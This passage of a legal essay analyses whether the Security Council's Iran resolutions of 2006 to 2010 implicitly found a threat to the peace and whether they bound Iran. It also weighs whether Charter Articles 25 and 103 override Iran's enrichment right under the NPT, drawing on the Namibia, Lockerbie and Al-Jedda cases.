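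Two resolutions on North Korea from the same year show that the Council had other wording available. Sixteen days earlier, after North Korean missile launches, the UN Security Council (2006) had reaffirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". In October, after North Korea announced a nuclear test, the Council repeated this wording in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1718(2006)* (2006) and also determined that there was a clear threat to the peace. The American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test* notes that the Council had not explicitly invoked Chapter VII in its earlier resolutions on North Korea.

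| Resolution | Calls proliferation in general a threat | Finds a threat in the case at hand | Charter basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1695, North Korea, 15 July 2006 | Yes | No | No explicit mention of Chapter VII |
| 1696, Iran, 31 July 2006 | No | No | Chapter VII, Article 40 |
| 1718, North Korea, 14 October 2006 | Yes | Yes | Chapter VII, Article 41 |

In July, the Council used its Chapter VII powers for Iran but not for North Korea, although it spoke of a threat only in North Korea's case.

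A lawyer defending Resolution 1696 would argue that the determination is implied. The Charter prescribes no wording for it. Article 40 belongs to Chapter VII, which applies only to threats to the peace or worse, so the Council must have judged that there was at least a threat when it invoked the article. The Council had also reaffirmed two weeks earlier that proliferation as such is a threat, and it hardly needed to repeat this for "proliferation risks" to carry the same meaning. Article 40 also allows provisional measures before the Council makes recommendations or decides on measures under Article 39, which suggests that the Council may act while it is still forming its view.

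The opposing case also rests on the text of Article 40, which places provisional measures before the Council's decision on how to respond to a threat, but not before its determination that a threat exists. In Resolution 598 of 1987, which demanded a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq, the Council determined that there was a breach of the peace before invoking Articles 39 and 40 together. It was still making such findings in 2006, when it found a threat in North Korea's case eleven weeks after its resolution on Iran. RSIS (2006), a research school in Singapore, wrote that this finding "enabled" the Council to impose binding sanctions. The facts also differed, since North Korea claimed to have tested a bomb and Iran had only begun to test small numbers of centrifuges. The different wording may simply mean that the Council had not yet concluded that Iran was a threat.

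The debate gives little support to the argument for an implied finding. Nine Council members spoke after the vote, and only the American ambassador, John Bolton, called Iran's conduct a threat to international peace and security. He was referring to "the pursuit of nuclear weapons", which the IAEA had not found. The Russian ambassador described the suspension as an interim measure to clear up questions and restore trust. He stressed that any further measures must exclude military force, and Tanzania gave the same exclusion as an essential reason for its vote. An express finding under Article 39 would have opened the way to sanctions and to the use of force under Article 42. Some members probably accepted the order only because there was no such finding.

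Ford avoids much of the difficulty by reading Resolution 1696 as a provisional measure that imposed no binding obligation. But the Russian, British and French ambassadors all said the resolution made suspension mandatory, and China reminded Iran of its duty under Article 25 to carry out the Council's resolutions.

On balance, the better reading is that the Council implicitly determined that a threat to the peace existed. Fourteen members voted for a text that named Chapter VII and set out to bind Iran, which would have been incoherent if they believed the chapter did not apply. But an unstated finding is hard to test. Had the Council named a threat, Iran could have asked whether it existed and, later, whether it had passed. The phrase "proliferation risks" gave Iran much less to contest. Zarif told the Council that the same permanent members had not considered Iraq's 1980 invasion of Iran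 a threat to international peace. Because the Council has such wide discretion over what counts as a threat, it has more reason to state its findings.

### Lost confidence as a standard

Without a stated threat, the case for the order depended on lost confidence in Iran. ElBaradei had used this idea since at least November 2004, when he told the Board that Iran's concealment had created a "confidence deficit" (quoted in Scoop's *'Jury Is Still Out' On Iran's Nuclear Ambitions*).

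The argument for acting on lost confidence is that proof of intent comes late, if at all. Inspectors cannot determine intent from the centrifuges, and the agency has little authority to look for evidence of it in weapons research. Meanwhile, the state gains experience. The British ambassador told the Council that continued enrichment, even for research, would give Iran the know-how to make material for weapons, and that this was "not a risk that we can afford to take". Another argument is that Iran caused the doubt by hiding its work for almost two decades, so it is fairer to ask Iran to accept a pause than to ask its neighbours to live with the consequences of a mistake.

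A state cannot prove a negative, and some of the agency's requests came close to asking Iran to do so. Iran said that it had done no work on a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2, between 1995 and 2002. The agency asked it to search for supporting documents, but if Iran was telling the truth, there was no work to document. Iran also said that a single handwritten page was all that remained of the network's 1987 offer of centrifuge equipment. The agency thought that there should be more, and Iran could not show that there was not.

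But the objection about proving a negative excuses Iran only for the questions it could not answer, and Iran chose not to answer others. It could have handed over a copy of the 15-page document, discussed the alleged work on explosives and missiles instead of refusing to address it, and let inspectors interview the physics centre's former head when they first asked.

The more damaging objection is the lack of a defined point at which confidence would be restored. In February 2007 ElBaradei wanted Iran to let the agency "fully reconstruct the history" of the programme (UN News, *Iran continues nuclear enrichment in breach of Security Council call, UN reports*, 2007). In March he said that confidence would return only when Iran answered all the agency's questions about its past activities (UN News, 2007). Iran could finish answering a fixed list of questions, but a full history may never be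 complete. The British ambassador promised a procedure for reviewing the moratorium once "international confidence" had returned, but did not say who would decide that it had. If the Council decided, any permanent member could withhold its confidence for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### What later findings showed

In August 2007 Iran and the agency agreed a work plan, and they then resolved most of the outstanding questions. According to the Congressional Research Service, by June 2008 ElBaradei considered one major issue still open, the possible military dimensions of the programme. Iran disputed the authenticity of some of the evidence and said that answering the agency's questions would expose secrets about its conventional forces and missiles. The agency offered ways to protect such information, but Iran did not supply what the agency asked for.

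In December 2007, US intelligence agencies published the main judgements of their National Intelligence Estimate *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. They concluded with high confidence that Iran's military had worked on nuclear weapons under government direction until the autumn of 2003 and had then stopped. By nuclear weapons work they meant weapon design and secret uranium conversion and enrichment, not activity at the declared plants. They had only moderate confidence that the work had not restarted by mid-2007, and they did not know whether Iran intended to build a weapon.

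The IAEA later reached a similar conclusion. In November 2011 its director general, Yukiya Amano, reported credible information that Iran had carried out activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device. He said they had taken place in a structured programme before the end of 2003, and that some might still be going on. In his final assessment of December 2015, he described a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and some activities afterwards. He found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and certain technical skills, and that the agency had no credible sign that any of it continued after 2009.

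These findings support the Board's doubts of 2005 and 2006, when the agency could not rule out hidden work. Iran had done hidden work, some of it aimed at a weapon. The findings do not support Bolton's claim of July 2006 that Iran was pursuing nuclear weapons. His own government later estimated that the weapons programme had stopped almost three years before he spoke. The evidence for a threat to the peace was probably wrong if the threat was an active weapons programme, but good if it was a state that had secretly worked on a weapon and was now mastering enrichment. The Council could not have known at the time how good that evidence was.

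The timeline gives some support to both sides of the argument about confidence. Almost ten years passed between the referral and the final assessment, so if the Council had waited for proof, it would have waited throughout the growth of Iran's enrichment programme. But Iran remained under suspicion all that time for work that had mostly ended before the Board first voted.

The way the Board closed the file in 2015 suggests that a defined endpoint was possible. In July Iran and the agency agreed a "road map", a schedule of steps ending with Amano's assessment. Iran completed the steps, and on 15 December the Board closed its consideration of the matter, even though Amano had just reported some weapons work and Iran had always denied doing any. The Board accepted much less than the full history ElBaradei had once asked for, and it could do so because the parties had written down in advance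 what Iran had to do.

The closure covered only the questions then on the list. Inspectors later detected uranium particles at three sites that Iran had never declared. Iran's failure to explain the particles at two of these sites contributed to the Board's second non-compliance finding, in June 2025.

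## Writing an order that binds: Resolutions 1696 to 1929

By July 2006 the Council had a finding of non-compliance and a list of unanswered questions, but Iran still had no legal duty to stop enriching uranium. Whether a resolution created that duty would depend on its wording. Only the Council's decisions are binding, and a resolution usually mixes them with appeals, requests and expressions of concern without labeling which is which.

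### The test in the Namibia opinion

Lawyers usually distinguish the Council's binding decisions from its recommendations with a test that the International Court of Justice (1971) set out in an advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate and stayed after the UN ended the mandate. In Resolution 276 of 1970, the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called on other states to avoid dealings inconsistent with that declaration. It then asked the Court what legal consequences followed for states.

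The Court found no support for the argument that Article 25 of the Charter makes only enforcement measures under Chapter VII binding. Article 25 refers to "the decisions of the Security Council" in general and is not in Chapter VII. If it covered only enforcement measures, it would be superfluous, because Articles 48 and 49 already oblige members to carry out enforcement decisions.

Another argument was that the Council had only exhorted states to act. The Court answered that a reader must analyse the language case by case, and it listed what to examine:

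- the terms of the resolution
- the discussions leading to it
- the Charter provisions the Council invoked
- any other circumstances that help to determine its legal consequences

The Court then held two paragraphs of Resolution 276 binding, although one of them begins with "calls upon". Its stated reason was that the Council had recalled members' obligations under Article 25 in a resolution the previous year. That is weak evidence, and four of the fifteen judges voted against the conclusion that other UN members had to treat South Africa's presence as illegal. No single verb therefore determines whether a resolution is binding, and a drafter who wants certainty should make every indicator support the same reading.

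According to the International Court of Justice, a Council decision also binds members that voted against it and members without a seat on the Council. If Resolution 1696 contained a decision, it bound Qatar, which voted against it, and Iran, which had no vote.

### Resolution 1696 line by line

The verb "decides" appears only in the last paragraph of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1696 (2006)*, where the Council decides to keep the matter on its agenda. Any argument that the rest of the resolution binds Iran must therefore rely on other wording.

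The preamble recalls the right of NPT parties to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The phrase closely follows Article IV but omits the word "inalienable" and moves the condition "in conformity with Articles I and II" from the end of the clause to the beginning. The drafters probably found it awkward to call a right inalienable in a text that ordered a state to stop exercising part of it. The omission has little legal effect, since a preamble cannot amend the NPT, and some members did not seem to notice it. When the Council repeated the phrase in December, Argentina's ambassador said he had voted in favour because the text reaffirmed "an inalienable right".

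In the last line of Resolution 1696's preamble, the Council states that it is acting under Article 40 "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". The IAEA's Board had no power to make the suspension mandatory, so the Council was supplying the binding force itself. The stated aim covers only the suspension, although the Board had asked Iran for several other steps.

In paragraph 1 the Council "calls upon" Iran to take all the Board's steps, which included ratifying the additional protocol and reconsidering the heavy-water reactor. In paragraph 2 it "demands" that Iran "shall suspend" all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research and development, under IAEA verification. The change of verb suggests that the Council chose both words deliberately. Given the stated aim, paragraph 2 is an order and paragraph 1 is an appeal, although the Court found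 in the Namibia case that a "calls upon" paragraph could bind.

Paragraph 5 is weaker still, because the Council calls on all states to prevent transfers that could help Iran's enrichment and missile programmes only "in accordance with their national legal authorities and legislation". If a state's laws did not allow it to block a shipment, it would not have breached the resolution by letting the shipment through.

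Resolution 1696 set 31 August as the date by which the director general had to report whether Iran had suspended enrichment. The United Nations announced in its headline that Iran had to suspend by then, and the British ambassador later called the date a deadline, but the demand itself contains no date. On a strict reading, Iran therefore had to stop at once and had a month before it risked sanctions. If Iran had not complied by 31 August, the Council intended to adopt measures under Article 41, though these would need "further decisions" and so would not follow automatically.

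The debate supports the same reading. Several ambassadors called the suspension mandatory, and Zarif, who denied that the Council could lawfully make it so, complained that the vote completed a series of efforts "aimed at making the suspension of uranium enrichment mandatory". However, these speeches came after the vote, so strictly they belong to the surrounding circumstances. The discussions that led to the text took place in private.

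The Council's use of Article 40 leaves some doubt about whether Resolution 1696 was binding. That article lets the Council "call upon" the parties to comply with provisional measures, and this mild wording gives some support to Ford's view that the resolution created no obligation. But under the Namibia test, the resolution's stated aim, the word "shall" and the debate outweigh the Charter's wording.

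### Stronger verbs in Resolution 1737

The Council removed most of the doubt on 23 December 2006. In Resolution 1737, which the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) reproduces, it "decides" that Iran "shall without further delay suspend" enrichment-related and reprocessing activities. It also ordered Iran to stop work on heavy-water projects, a step it had only called for in July. The preamble describes the new measures as giving effect to the Council's "decisions". Article 41 uses the same expression, so the Council was treating its July demand as a decision it could now enforce.

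It remained unclear whether Iran was obliged to ratify the additional protocol. In paragraph 1 the Council "affirms" that Iran "shall" take the steps required by the Board, which included ratification, but in paragraph 8 it only "calls upon" Iran to ratify. The American ambassador said that the resolution required ratification, and the Congressional Research Service also lists it among the resolutions' requirements. Paragraph 8 is more specific, however, and its wording suggests that ratification was not mandatory. There was also good reason for caution, because an order to ratify would turn a state's consent to a treaty into a formality.

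The Council had a better way to widen inspectors' access. In the same paragraph 8, it decided that Iran "shall provide such access and cooperation as the IAEA requests" to verify the suspension and resolve the outstanding issues. Iran therefore had to grant the agency's requests whether or not it ratified the protocol, even those that ElBaradei had described as going beyond the protocol and the safeguards agreement.

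### The six resolutions compared

| Resolution | Vote | Charter article | What Iran had to stop | Sanctions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1696, 31 July 2006 | 14 to 1 (Qatar against) | 40 | Enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research | None; states asked to be vigilant about transfers |
| 1737, 23 December 2006 | 15 to 0 | 41 | The same, plus heavy-water projects | Ban on supplying sensitive nuclear and missile items; ban on Iran exporting them; asset freeze on listed people and bodies |
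| 1747, 24 March 2007 | 15 to 0 | 41 | The same, plus arms exports | More asset freezes; states asked to limit heavy arms sales and new loans to the government |
| 1803, 3 March 2008 | 14 to 0 (Indonesia abstained) | 41 | No new nuclear activity | Travel ban on some listed people; wider ban on dual-use goods; states asked to watch Iranian banks and inspect some cargo |
| 1835, 27 September 2008 | 15 to 0 | None | No new activity | None |
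| 1929, 9 June 2010 | 12 to 2 (Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstained) | 41 | The same, plus building new enrichment plants and work on missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | Ban on selling Iran most heavy weapons; asset freezes on companies linked to the Revolutionary Guards and on shipping firms; seizure of banned cargo |

Unlike the other resolutions, Resolution 1835 named no Charter article and added no duty. In it, the Council called on Iran to comply with "its obligations" under the earlier resolutions. That phrase is useful evidence that all fifteen members regarded the earlier demands as binding.

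Countries voted against the resolutions or abstained for different reasons. Qatar's ambassador, Nassir Al-Nasser, objected mainly to the timing of Resolution 1696. He said that his region was "inflamed" and that Iran had not rejected the latest offer of incentives but had asked for more time to answer it. Iran had promised a reply by 22 August, and he saw no harm in waiting. He also pointed out that Qatar lay within 200 kilometres of the reactors concerned and was committed to keeping nuclear weapons out of the Middle East.

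The war in Lebanon strengthened Al-Nasser's complaint. Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work, counted at least 433 dead in Lebanon and 51 in Israel shortly before the vote. The Council had not managed to call for a ceasefire, and on 13 July the United States had vetoed a Qatari-sponsored draft on Gaza. Al-Nasser remarked that the Council had waited longer to act on more urgent questions.

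The French ambassador replied, in effect, that more time would not help, because in three meetings Iran had shown no willingness to discuss the substance of the offer. The text gave Qatar part of what it wanted, since the sanctions date of 31 August fell nine days after Iran's promised reply, but Iran would now have to reply while under an order to suspend enrichment. In December Qatar voted for sanctions. Al-Nasser said he did not doubt Iran's sincerity, but that other states needed guarantees from the IAEA, and he welcomed the provision for lifting the measures if Iran complied.

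Indonesia abstained on Resolution 1803 partly because Iran had been answering the IAEA's questions under the work plan of August 2007. Indonesia's ambassador, Marty Natalegawa, was not convinced that more sanctions would help while that cooperation continued. Brazil and Turkey voted against Resolution 1929 because they had just negotiated a fuel swap with Iran.

### What the drafters had to choose

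The first choice was between a suspension and a permanent halt. The E3 had asked for a permanent halt in August 2005. A permanent halt would have dealt with the main weakness of a suspension, which leaves the machines and staff in place. But it would not have been a provisional measure under Article 40, and it would have been much harder to reconcile with the right the Council had just recalled. It would also have lost votes. Russia supported an interim measure, and Tanzania voted for both texts in 2006 on the understanding that they did not restrict Iran's right to civilian nuclear energy.

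In December, Zarif objected that suspension was a stopgap to allow time for a solution, and that Iran had already suspended enrichment for two years without getting one. He believed that the United States and the E3 meant to prolong the suspension indefinitely. His suspicion was reasonable after the 2005 offer, and the Council did little to answer it, since none of the resolutions sets a date or a test for when Iran may resume enrichment.

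Including research and development in the suspension was the hardest part to reconcile with Article IV, which names research first among the protected activities. The British ambassador defended it with his argument about know-how, which is strong for centrifuges because a small test cascade uses the same machines as a production plant. Operators must learn to run those machines before they can build a large cascade. An exemption for research would also have covered much of what Iran was doing in 2006.

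But a ban on research is difficult to police. Inspectors can count centrifuges and seal equipment, but they are unlikely to find calculations on a computer or component tests that use no uranium. Iran could also object that the limit kept changing. Zarif said the threshold on enrichment was as arbitrary as the previous ones. A narrower ban on running, assembling and testing centrifuges would have stopped the most useful learning, and inspectors could have checked compliance much more fully.

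Council members disagreed about how much of Iran's economy the sanctions should cover. China stressed that the measures of December 2006 were limited, reversible and aimed at sensitive nuclear work and missiles. Russia insisted that cooperation in areas outside the restrictions should continue. The Council therefore exempted equipment for light-water reactors and low-enriched uranium in finished fuel assemblies for them, which protected Russia's supplies to Bushehr. It also let states release frozen money for food, rent and medical treatment.

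The case for broader sanctions depends on their purpose. In the preamble to Resolution 1737, the Council said it wanted to "persuade" Iran to comply and to "constrain" its development of sensitive technology. A ban on centrifuge parts works well as a constraint but does less to persuade, because a government that values enrichment highly can bear a shortage of parts more easily than a loss of income. The Council moved gradually towards economic pressure, with measures on loans in 2007, banks in 2008 and shipping in 2010, but it never banned Iranian oil exports or ordinary trade. In exchange for this restraint, the sponsors won unanimous votes for the first two rounds of sanctions.

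The Council also withheld any authority to use force, mainly by naming Article 41, which covers only measures short of armed force, instead of invoking Chapter VII as a whole. It took this precaution after the United States and the United Kingdom had relied on earlier Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq in 2003. In December Russia's ambassador repeated that the measures did not permit force, and Argentina's ambassador welcomed that limit.

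Naming Article 41 weakened the threat against Iran, which knew that defiance would bring more sanctions and that any further step would need a new vote. A sponsor who wanted maximum pressure might have preferred to leave open whether the resolution permitted force, but that would have risked Tanzania's vote, and a Russian veto would have left the sponsors with no binding order. The reference to Article 41 denied states the Council's permission to attack, though they could still claim another legal basis, such as self-defence.

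### The exit clause

Resolution 1737 set conditions for suspending the sanctions and for terminating them, and the Council repeated both in the later rounds. The Council would suspend the measures "if and for so long as" Iran suspended all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research, and the IAEA verified the suspension. It would terminate them once it determined that Iran had fully complied with the resolutions and met the requirements of the IAEA Board. If the IAEA's director general reported after 60 days that Iran had not complied, the Council would adopt further measures.

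The pause was the easier route for Iran because the condition covered only enrichment and reprocessing. Iran did not have to answer every question about its past or stop work on the heavy-water reactor. Both sides could also return to their earlier positions if talks failed. This reversibility was the main appeal, and China, France and Japan all mentioned it when explaining their votes.

The clause did not make relief automatic. It said the Council "shall" suspend or terminate the measures, which on the natural reading required another decision, so any permanent member could have vetoed relief even after the IAEA had confirmed the halt. The Council could have written that the measures would lapse on the day the director general certified a full suspension. That would have given Iran a firmer incentive, but it would also have left a decision worth a great deal of money to an official whose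 report the Council could not easily reverse.

A larger gap is that the exit clause sets conditions for ending the sanctions, but the resolutions set none for ending Iran's duty to keep enrichment suspended. Iran could have complied fully, seen the sanctions lifted and still been required to keep its centrifuges idle until the Council chose to release it. The Council terminated the resolutions as part of the 2015 settlement.

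### The offers of 2006 and 2008

The conditions for resuming enrichment appeared in the offers that accompanied the orders. On 6 June 2006 Javier Solana, the European Union's foreign policy chief, brought Iran a proposal from China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the text published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the six would reaffirm Iran's "inalienable right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". All five permanent members of the Council were therefore willing to use the word "inalienable" in an offer, although the Council left it out of its resolution eight weeks later. The quoted phrase did not mention enrichment, however.

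The six also offered to support new light-water reactors in Iran through joint projects and to suspend the Council's discussion of Iran once negotiations resumed. The British ambassador added that Iran would receive legally binding assurances of nuclear fuel, would not have to depend on a single foreign supplier, and would gain trade benefits. In return, Iran had to cooperate fully with the IAEA and suspend enrichment and reprocessing during the talks.

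The offer improved on the European one of 2005 in an important respect. The Europeans had asked Iran to renounce the fuel cycle and wait for their consent to any change. The six instead proposed to review the whole agreement once the IAEA had confirmed that the outstanding issues were resolved and that Iran had no undeclared activities or material, and once international confidence had returned. The offer did not specify who would judge whether confidence had returned.

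In Resolution 1696 the Council endorsed the proposals, and it later attached them to Resolution 1747. This gave the proposals political weight but did not bind the six governments, which would owe Iran reactors and fuel only under an agreement they had yet to negotiate. Iran would have had to suspend enrichment first, in exchange for talks. In its August reply, Iran offered talks but did not accept suspension as a condition.

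Solana returned to Tehran on 14 June 2008 with a revised version. The six said they were ready to treat Iran's nuclear programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT once confidence in its peaceful nature had been restored. Since several such states enrich uranium, this was the closest the six had come to accepting that Iran might one day do the same. To make the first step smaller, they also proposed six weeks of preliminary talks during which Iran would add no centrifuges and the six would seek no new sanctions, an arrangement known as "freeze-for-freeze". Iran could have kept its existing centrifuges running during those weeks, although the binding resolutions required it to stop them.

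Iran did not accept this either, and the Council adopted Resolution 1835 that September. In 2010 the Council attached the 2008 offer, which promised Iran eventual equal treatment, as an annex to Resolution 1929, the harshest of the six resolutions.

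## Testing whether the order prevails over the treaty right: Charter Articles 25 and 103

Iran enriched uranium throughout the period of the six resolutions and kept citing Article IV of the NPT. It was probably obliged to stop, as its critics say, but Article 103 of the UN Charter may have little to do with that obligation. The critics usually argue that the Charter ranks above the NPT, and Article 103 is the Charter article they cite most often.

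### The standard argument

Reed gave the plainest version in August 2006, three weeks after the Council adopted Resolution 1696. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. In Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions.
2. Resolution 1696 contains such a decision, so Iran's duty to suspend enrichment is an obligation under the Charter.
3. Under Article 103, members' obligations under the Charter prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement.
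4. The NPT is another international agreement, so the duty to suspend prevails over Article IV.

Reed thought that Article 103 settled the point "without room for dispute", and many specialists agreed. The legal scholar Ryan Goodman collected some of their statements in Just Security's *Expert Opinion on Iran’s “Right” to Enrich Uranium*, published in November 2013 as negotiators met in Geneva. Michael Glennon of Tufts University said that Charter obligations "trump any inconsistent treaty", and that challenging the legality of the UN's actions at that stage would be "diplomatic suicide". Orde Kittrie of Arizona State University wrote that Council decisions prevail over "rights under the NPT or any other treaty". Goodman argued only that this view was strong enough to rule out talk of an "unambiguous right" to enrich, without claiming that it was correct.

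Iran International, a Persian-language news channel, made much the same argument in August 2025, during the dispute over snapback. It said that Article 25 obliges states to carry out Council decisions and that Article 103 places those duties above conflicting treaties, among which it counted the JCPOA. In its June 2026 letter to the IAEA, Iran relies on a different point, that if Resolution 2231 permanently ended the earlier resolutions, no Charter obligation remains for Article 103 to place above a treaty.

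### A right that Iran need not use

The standard argument is weakest when it applies a rule about conflicting obligations to a treaty right. Two obligations conflict, in the strict sense, when a state cannot obey one without breaking the other. Article IV of the NPT does not oblige Iran to enrich uranium. Most parties to the treaty have never built an enrichment plant, and none has breached it by not having one. If Iran had switched off its centrifuges in August 2006, it would have complied with both the resolution and the NPT.

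On this strict reading, there is no conflict for Article 103 to resolve, and Article 25 alone is enough to make the order binding. A landowner with the right to build on a field can still promise a neighbour to leave it empty for a year, and that promise binds without any rule about which document ranks higher. Larry Johnson, a former UN assistant secretary-general for legal affairs, described the order in much this way in one of the statements Goodman collected. He wrote that the Council had required the suspension "over and above" Iran's obligations under the NPT and its safeguards agreement.

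The Carnegie Endowment (2006) argued that the NPT gives no explicit right to enrichment technology. If so, the case for relying on Article 25 alone is even stronger, because a treaty that merely does not prohibit enrichment gives a state no right to invoke against a Council order.

Article 103 still matters for the sanctions. A government that had promised Iran sensitive nuclear items, as part of the exchange that Article IV calls for, could not both keep that promise and obey the ban in Resolution 1737. Article 103 determines which commitment it must keep. A commenter signing as Marko gave a similar example on Opinio Juris' *Why Is the New Agreement Between P5+1 and Iran Not Void?* (2013). If two states have a free-trade treaty and the Council imposes trade sanctions on one of them, the other does not have to allow the trade until the Council lifts the sanctions.

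The purpose of Article 103 supports Kittrie's broader reading, under which the article overrides rights as well as obligations. Kolb (2004), in *Does Article 103 of the Charter of the United Nations Apply*, says its main aim is to make UN action to maintain peace effective, though he finds the provision full of uncertainties. It would be strange if states could escape a Council measure by drafting their treaties in terms of rights. But a treaty right against another state normally comes with an obligation on that state, so the strict reading already covers most such cases. It doesn't cover bare freedoms, which impose no duty on anyone else, but Article 25 suffices for those.

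Whichever reading is correct, Iran had to stop enriching if the order was valid. In Article 25, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", so anyone defending the order on that article alone must show that the Council acted within the Charter. Relying on Article 103 would not remove that requirement, because an order outside the Council's powers would create no Charter obligation.

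Writers also disagree about what happens to the right while the resolutions apply. *Does Iran Have an "Inalienable Right" to Enrich Uranium?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, treats the resolutions as negating Iran's claim. Kevin Jon Heller, who wrote the Opinio Juris post, considered the right nullified "at least for now" and asked whether the 2013 interim deal was void for the same reason. Marko's account is more exact. Article 103 suspends a conflicting duty only while the conflict lasts, and a right that Iran may not exercise because of Article 25 should likewise revive when the conflict ends. This also explains why the preamble to Resolution 1696 recalls the right to peaceful nuclear energy, which the Council would hardly have done if it were abolishing that right.

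### Lockerbie: treaty rights at the provisional stage

The closest precedent comes from the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, which exploded over Lockerbie, Scotland, on 21 December 1988. In November 1991 an American grand jury indicted two Libyans for placing the bomb, and the United States and the United Kingdom demanded that Libya surrender them for trial.

Libya relied on the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation that requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory to extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Libya said that it had opened an inquiry, that its law forbade the extradition of nationals and that the United States had refused to help its investigators. On 3 March 1992 it asked the International Court of Justice to protect its rights under the convention by ordering the United States not to coerce it into surrendering the men.

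On 31 March, three days after the hearings closed and before the Court had ruled, the Council adopted Resolution 748 under Chapter VII. It determined that Libya's failure to respond to the Council's earlier requests was a threat to the peace, decided that Libya must comply, and set sanctions to begin on 15 April.

On 14 April the Court declined, by eleven votes to five, to order the measures Libya wanted. The International Court of Justice's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992) gives the reasoning. Article 25 required both states to carry out Council decisions, and at first sight this included Resolution 748. Under Article 103, that duty prevailed over their obligations under the Montreal Convention. Whatever the position had been before the resolution, the rights Libya claimed could not "now be regarded as appropriate for protection" by provisional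 measures. The Court reasoned the same way in Libya's parallel case against the United Kingdom, according to the Court's *Summaries of Judgments*.

The Court thus went from obligations to rights without explaining the step. It may have assumed that each right Libya claimed matched an American obligation, such as the duty to assist a criminal inquiry. Or it may have thought that any treaty entitlement gives way to a Council decision. The second explanation would help the case against Iran, and it has some support in the facts. The Court applied Article 103 even though Libya could have obeyed both the convention and the Council by surrendering the suspects. The convention let Libya choose between extradition and prosecution, although Libya's own law barred extradition.

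But the ruling does not settle the matter, because the Court said it could make no definitive findings of law at that stage, and the parties ended the case in 2003 without a judgment on the merits.

The Council's wording was also clearer in 1992 than in 2006. Paragraph 7 of Resolution 748 (1992) called on all states to act in accordance with the resolution "notwithstanding the existence of any rights or obligations" under earlier agreements. Resolution 1696 (2006) has no such clause, and its preamble recalls the right that Iran was claiming. Using the 1992 wording in a future resolution would not extend Article 103, which only an amendment to the Charter could do, but would make it very hard to argue that the Council had meant to leave treaty rights intact.

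### Al-Jedda: two courts on what counts as an obligation

British troops held Mr Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British national, in Iraq from October 2004 to December 2007. They suspected him of recruiting terrorists and conspiring to smuggle detonation equipment. He denied this and was never charged. He complained that his internment breached his right to liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

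The British government responded that Article 103 made its obligation to detain Al-Jedda override the convention. It argued that this obligation arose from Resolution 1546 and related resolutions, in which the Council had authorised a multinational force to take "all necessary measures" for security in Iraq. Al-Jedda replied that there was no conflict because an authorisation permits action but does not require it. In Iran's case, the optional side of the supposed conflict is the treaty rather than the Charter.

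In December 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, rejected Al-Jedda's argument in *R (on the application of Al-Jedda) v Secretary of State for Defence*. Lord Bingham gave three reasons. First, while Britain was an occupying power it had a duty to keep public order, which could require it to detain dangerous people, and the later resolutions seemed meant to continue that arrangement. Second, the Council has no army and cannot order states to send theirs, so in practice it can only authorise willing states to act, and a conflicting treaty could block those authorisations if they fell outside Article 103. Third, he thought "obligations" should not have a narrow, contract-based meaning where peace was at stake. Britain had no duty to detain this particular man, but it had to use its power of detention when security made that imperative.

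Lord Bingham added that the words "any other international agreement" in Article 103 allowed no exception for special categories of treaty, even human rights treaties. If those treaties are not exempt, it is hard to see why the NPT should be.

In July 2011 the European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result in *Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom*. The judgment records that the United Kingdom repeated its argument about Article 103. The judges presumed that the Council does not mean to make states violate fundamental human rights, and they expected clear language if it did. According to a case note, *Al-Jedda v United Kingdom* (2011), the court had to interpret the resolution so as to minimise the arbitrary detention it sanctioned or required. The court found that the Council had authorised Britain to contribute to security but had not obliged it to intern anyone. Britain's obligations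 therefore did not conflict, and it had violated Article 5.

The two courts disagreed about what the Council had required, and the Strasbourg court did not need to decide whether a real obligation to intern would have prevailed. The 2011 ruling is therefore of limited use to Iran. The order to suspend enrichment was explicit, especially from December 2006, and leaves little ambiguity to resolve in Iran's favour. The presumption also protected individuals, whose rights the UN exists partly to promote, and a court might refuse to extend it to a government's right to enrich uranium.

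The method could still help Iran where the wording is uncertain. For example, a court that expected clear language before finding an obligation would probably hold that the Council did not oblige Iran to ratify the additional protocol.

### If the right is older than the NPT

Iran's defenders have another argument, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority only over obligations under an "international agreement". *Let's Get Into the Legalities* (Coffey 2016), a doctoral thesis on Iran's legal position, argues that the article does not give them priority over custom or other general international law. It cites several judges in the Lockerbie litigation. Judge Rezek wrote in 1998 that Article 103 "is not designed to operate to the detriment of customary international law". Judge Oda had suggested in 1992 that the litigation would have been different if Libya had relied on general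 international law rather than the Montreal Convention.

Coffey then argues that the right to peaceful nuclear energy belongs to that general law, because the NPT preserves the right from interference by "this Treaty" and so the right must have existed before the treaty. She compares this wording to Article 51 of the Charter, which says that nothing in the Charter shall impair the "inherent" right of self-defence. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice took those words to mean that the right of self-defence already existed in customary law and that the Charter only recognised it.

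The comparison supports Coffey on the origin of the right but weakens her argument about its strength. Under Article 51, the right of self-defence lasts only "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". If a right that states consider essential to survival can give way to the Council, a right to enrich uranium probably can too. Article 51 also protects self-defence from the Charter itself, while Article IV protects nuclear energy only from the NPT.

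A state can also give up a customary freedom by treaty, and Coffey's own account of the NPT depends on this. She argues that every state had a sovereign right to develop nuclear weapons before the treaty, and that the non-nuclear-weapon states gave it up by signing. If consent to the NPT could limit a sovereign right, so could consent to the Charter, in which those states agreed in advance to carry out Council decisions.

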